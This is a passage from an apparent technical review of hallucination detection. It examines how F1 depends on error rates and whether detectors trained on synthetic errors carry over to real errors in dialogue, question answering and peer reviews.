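F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector that flags one obvious error and nothing else has perfect precision but very low recall, so its F1 is close to zero.

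F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in the test data. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector that always catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of good replies. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every reply.

| Hallucinated replies in the test data | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
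| 50% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 31.4% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 1.7% | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The detector is equally good in every row. Synthetic datasets often contain at least as many bad replies as good ones, so a detector's F1 could fall sharply in use, where bad replies may be rarer, even if the synthetic errors exactly matched real ones.

This makes some comparisons between datasets hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that a detector based on GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.780 on summaries by models from around 2020, but only 0.130 on a late-2023 dataset that included summaries by GPT-4. They conclude that newer models make errors that are harder to detect. That is plausible, but F1 would also fall if newer models made fewer errors, even if those errors were no harder to detect.

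AuthenHallu gives an idea of how hard it is for models to detect run-time errors without special training. Ren and colleagues asked six open models to judge each reply. The best, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 0.64, with precision of 0.63 and recall of 0.65. The worst, Mistral-7B, had an F1 of 0.38, which is lower than flagging every reply would score. F1 fell slightly for five of the models when they were shown the first exchange while judging the second reply. These models are fairly small by current standards, so stronger ones would probably do better.

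### From synthetic training to run-time errors

Two studies trained detectors on synthetic errors in dialogue and tested them on errors that a model had made on its own. The older study, *Neural Path Hunter*, trained its detector on human replies with swapped names. It then tested the detector on 500 replies that GPT-2 had generated by greedy decoding, in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages.

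| Synthetic errors used in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 44.9% | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| Entity replaced by one from outside the nearby graph | 68.7% | 46.9% | 55.8% |
| Both kinds | 83.1% | 61.0% | 70.4% |

Training on even crude substitutions helped the detector find real errors. Including both kinds helped a great deal, although training only on swapped subjects and objects produced by far the worst detector. The best version still missed 39% of what the annotators had marked. GPT-2's errors were largely wrong names, like those in the training data, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that mostly adds attributes.

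Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4's replies. They trained the same small model, T5-base, on each synthetic set and measured its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful replies.

| Training data | KL divergence from the chatbot's errors | Macro-F1 on the chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| FADE | 1.527 | 0.625 |
| HaluEval | 0.671 | 0.702 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.340 | 0.762 |

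Detectors performed better when the set they were trained on matched the chatbot's errors more closely. A detector that instead prompted GPT-4 to judge the replies scored 0.608. The trained detector was also faster, taking 0.2 seconds per reply rather than 2.8.

Three datasets are too few to show that matching the kinds of error caused the improvement. The datasets also differ in their good examples, which are human replies in FADE and HaluEval but edited GPT-4 replies in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. When Zhang and colleagues kept their synthetic hallucinations but used the chatbot's unedited replies as the good examples, macro-F1 fell to 0.683, below HaluEval's score, so realistic errors alone were not enough to give their method its lead.

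The test was also easier than ordinary use. The researchers kept the 312 replies with clear labels for testing and used the 90 with less certain labels for development, so the score leaves out the cases people found hardest to judge.

The advantage mostly disappeared on conversations from another dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on OpenDialKG and then tested it on BEGIN, where the snippets are longer and are ordinary text instead of graph triples. It scored 0.518, compared with 0.455 for random guessing and 0.543 for a prompted GPT-4.

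### Errors missing from the training data

A developer can't list every mistake a system will make, so a useful detector has to catch kinds of error that weren't in its training data. Xie and colleagues tested this by leaving one of their three patterns out of that data at a time. The table gives F1 scores on OpenDialKG for the pattern in each column. "One generator" means a single language model wrote the training errors, and "several generators" means more than one did.

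| Detector | Inconsistent entity | Nonsensical response | Irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no training | 0.670 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| One generator, all patterns in training | 0.858 | 0.932 | 0.947 |
| One generator, this pattern left out | 0.451 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Several generators, all patterns in training | 0.829 | 0.931 | 0.948 |
| Several generators, this pattern left out | 0.762 | 0.865 | 0.896 |

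With one generator, leaving out nonsensical or irrelevant replies when training a detector made almost no difference. Nonsensical and irrelevant replies overlap, so training on one kind probably prepares a detector for the other. But a reply with a wrong name can still be relevant and fluent, so a detector that has learned to recognise replies that don't fit the conversation may miss a false attribution such as "J. K. Rowling wrote it".

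Mixing generators made the detectors much better at catching unseen entity errors. The different models may have made more varied mistakes, or the mixture may have stopped the detectors from relying on one model's style. On the other two collections, the score with one generator fell less, from 0.849 to 0.719 on ReDial and from 0.932 to 0.751 on SalesBot.

Xie and colleagues argue that these results reduce the concern that synthetic data misrepresent run-time hallucinations, because trained detectors still beat prompted ones on unseen patterns. The trained detectors did better on average, but not for entity errors on OpenDialKG, where the detector trained with one generator scored 0.451 and the prompted models scored 0.670. The test data were also synthetic. The kind of error was new to the detectors, but it came from the same pipeline as the training errors, whereas a run-time error can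 be new in both kind and origin.

Their other experiments suggest that it also matters which model produced the errors. Detectors trained on one model's errors averaged 0.938 on test errors from the same model and 0.846 on errors from other models. Training on errors from a mix of models raised the second figure to 0.878, and HaluEval's method gave 0.760. Three quarters of the replies in each dataset are false. If the test sets had the same proportion, a detector that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 0.86 for hallucinations.

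The style guidelines, which made the false replies read more like the good ones, helped detection only slightly. Training without them lowered F1 on OpenDialKG from 0.920 to 0.911, while training without the descriptions of error patterns lowered it to 0.852. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not carry over to a working system, and they expect their detectors to do worse on errors that take a lot of knowledge to spot.

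### When a benchmark is too easy

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) compared HaluEval's false answers with answers a person had made up. One non-expert answered from memory 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. Marín paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length, so that length couldn't reveal which was false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote plausible false answers to the same questions.

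The detection test used sentence embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar wording and subject matter are close together. A false answer counted as detected if the correct answer was closer to the question than the false answer was, so guessing would succeed half the time. The table shows the range of results across four embedding models.

| Source of the false answers | Detected |
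|---|---|
| HaluEval's question-answering data | 88–97% |
| One person answering from memory | 69–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to write false answers | 73–76% |

Marín concludes that high scores on HaluEval mostly come from traces a model leaves when told to write something false. But Claude was also told to write false answers, and they were about as hard to detect as the person's, so the instruction alone can't explain why HaluEval was easier. HaluEval also used different questions, and an older model wrote its answers under another procedure. Either difference could be the reason.

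The experiment is good evidence that success on one synthetic set may not carry over to another set of falsehoods. It is weaker evidence about hallucinations that occur in use, because it included none. Both the person and Claude were asked for wrong answers, and one person's mistakes may be unusual.

False answers that keep the form of the right one were especially hard to detect. Detection was 57% on technical and other subjects where answers follow a fixed template, compared with 88% on subjects where a false answer tended to bring in vocabulary from a neighbouring topic. Marín gives the example of naming Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. The two answers are so similar in wording and subject that embeddings can hardly separate them.

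### Real training data do not guarantee transfer

If detectors fail on new material mainly because they were trained on synthetic data, detectors trained on real errors should do much better. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) allows this comparison by testing how well seven detectors locate the hallucinated words in 6,461 human-annotated examples from six datasets. The tasks include question answering, summarisation and translation, but not dialogue.

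The table gives F1 scores for five of the detectors. The overall score is an average over six tasks, and the other columns give scores on two question-answering datasets. Huang and Lane describe PsiloQA's training errors as synthetic, while Belikova and Rykov classify them as semi-natural.

| Detector | Training data | RAGTruth questions | Mu-SHROOM questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | Synthetic or semi-natural | 0.072 | 0.556 | 0.239 |
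| FAVA | Synthetic | 0.695 | 0.463 | 0.381 |
| LettuceDetect | Human-labelled RAGTruth | 0.833 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| RAGTruth detector | Human-labelled RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.435 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | None, prompted only | 0.603 | 0.642 | 0.498 |

The two detectors trained on RAGTruth's natural errors did very well on new examples from that dataset. On Mu-SHROOM, which was unfamiliar to them, they had no advantage over FAVA, which was trained on synthetic errors. RAGTruth also supplies about 41% of the benchmark's examples and appears in three of its six tasks, which raises the two detectors' overall scores.

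Part of the problem is that detectors learn the error rate of their training data. About 96% of PsiloQA's training examples contain a hallucination, and the PsiloQA detector flags far too much when errors are rare. The summaries used to train the RAGTruth detector contain few hallucinated words, so it flags too little in summary datasets where such words are common. A synthetic dataset with realistic errors could cause the same trouble if it contained too many or too few of them.

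GPT-5-mini, which had no special training, was the most consistent across tasks. Letting it reason before answering raised its overall score from 0.425 to 0.498. It completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked passages. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of those misses to errors in the human labels, but no person checked its explanations, so that figure is only a rough guide.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a similar problem in detectors that use a model's internal activations. They trained them on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a hallucinated reply above a faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC of a simple linear classifier fell from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD, and that of SAPLMA,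 a published method, fell from 0.75 to 0.55.

They also found that a detector could score well on the real data by recognising the task, without learning anything about hallucination. RAGTruth includes a task in which models turn structured data into text, and about 86% of Llama 2 7B's replies to it contain hallucinations, compared with about 52% for question answering and 46% for summarisation. A rule that flagged every data-to-text reply and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71, almost as high as the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, a leading method.

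These studies weaken the case against synthetic data in particular, because they show that detectors trained on natural errors can also learn shortcuts and fail on new material. But the studies don't show that synthetic errors are just as good, because none of them trained the same detector on matched sets of natural and synthetic errors and tested both versions on a third set.

### Genuine errors in peer reviews

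The most encouraging evidence for synthetic data comes from work on reviews of scientific papers rather than on dialogue. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews, such as a wrong number or a false claim that the paper lacked a comparison. They then trained detectors to find these errors by checking each review against the paper.

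To test detectors on genuine errors, two experts read 1,161 reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference without seeing any detector's output. They found hallucinations in 20 of them, or 1.7%. The main detector, a version of Qwen3-32B, had been trained only on synthetic errors in reviews from another conference. The table compares it with the same model before this training and with Claude Opus 4.7. The false-alarm counts for the two comparison models are calculated from the published rates.

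| Detector | Errors caught, out of 20 | False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after synthetic training | 20 | 22.1% | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B without it | 19 | 29.5% | 337 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 0.3% | 3 | 85% |

The trained detector caught all 20 real errors, which shows that training on inserted errors need not stop a model from recognising real ones. But the untrained model had already caught 19. Training added one more and removed about a quarter of the false alarms. Because the test had only 20 errors, the trained detector's true recall could still be as low as about 83%.

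False alarms were also more common on genuine reviews than on synthetic ones. When Lin and colleagues tested the detector on NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors, its precision was 87% and its recall 85%. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered reviews, that implies a false-positive rate of about 13%, compared with 22.1% on the genuine set. Errors were also far more common in that test than in genuine reviews, which is why precision could be 87% there and only 7% on the genuine set.

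Some of the 252 false alarms could be real errors that the experts overlooked, but probably not many. In a separate check, experts examined 200 warnings from a larger set of 13,803 reviews and confirmed only 11. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector treated it as the reviewer's own.

The study's 20 errors came from human reviewers, which further limits what it can show about dialogue systems. People who misread a long paper may make different mistakes from a model that invents a detail about a film or names the wrong author.

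Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. An editor could reasonably reread 272 reviews to avoid missing an error, but a chatbot would be much harder to use if it held back more than a fifth of its good replies for checking.
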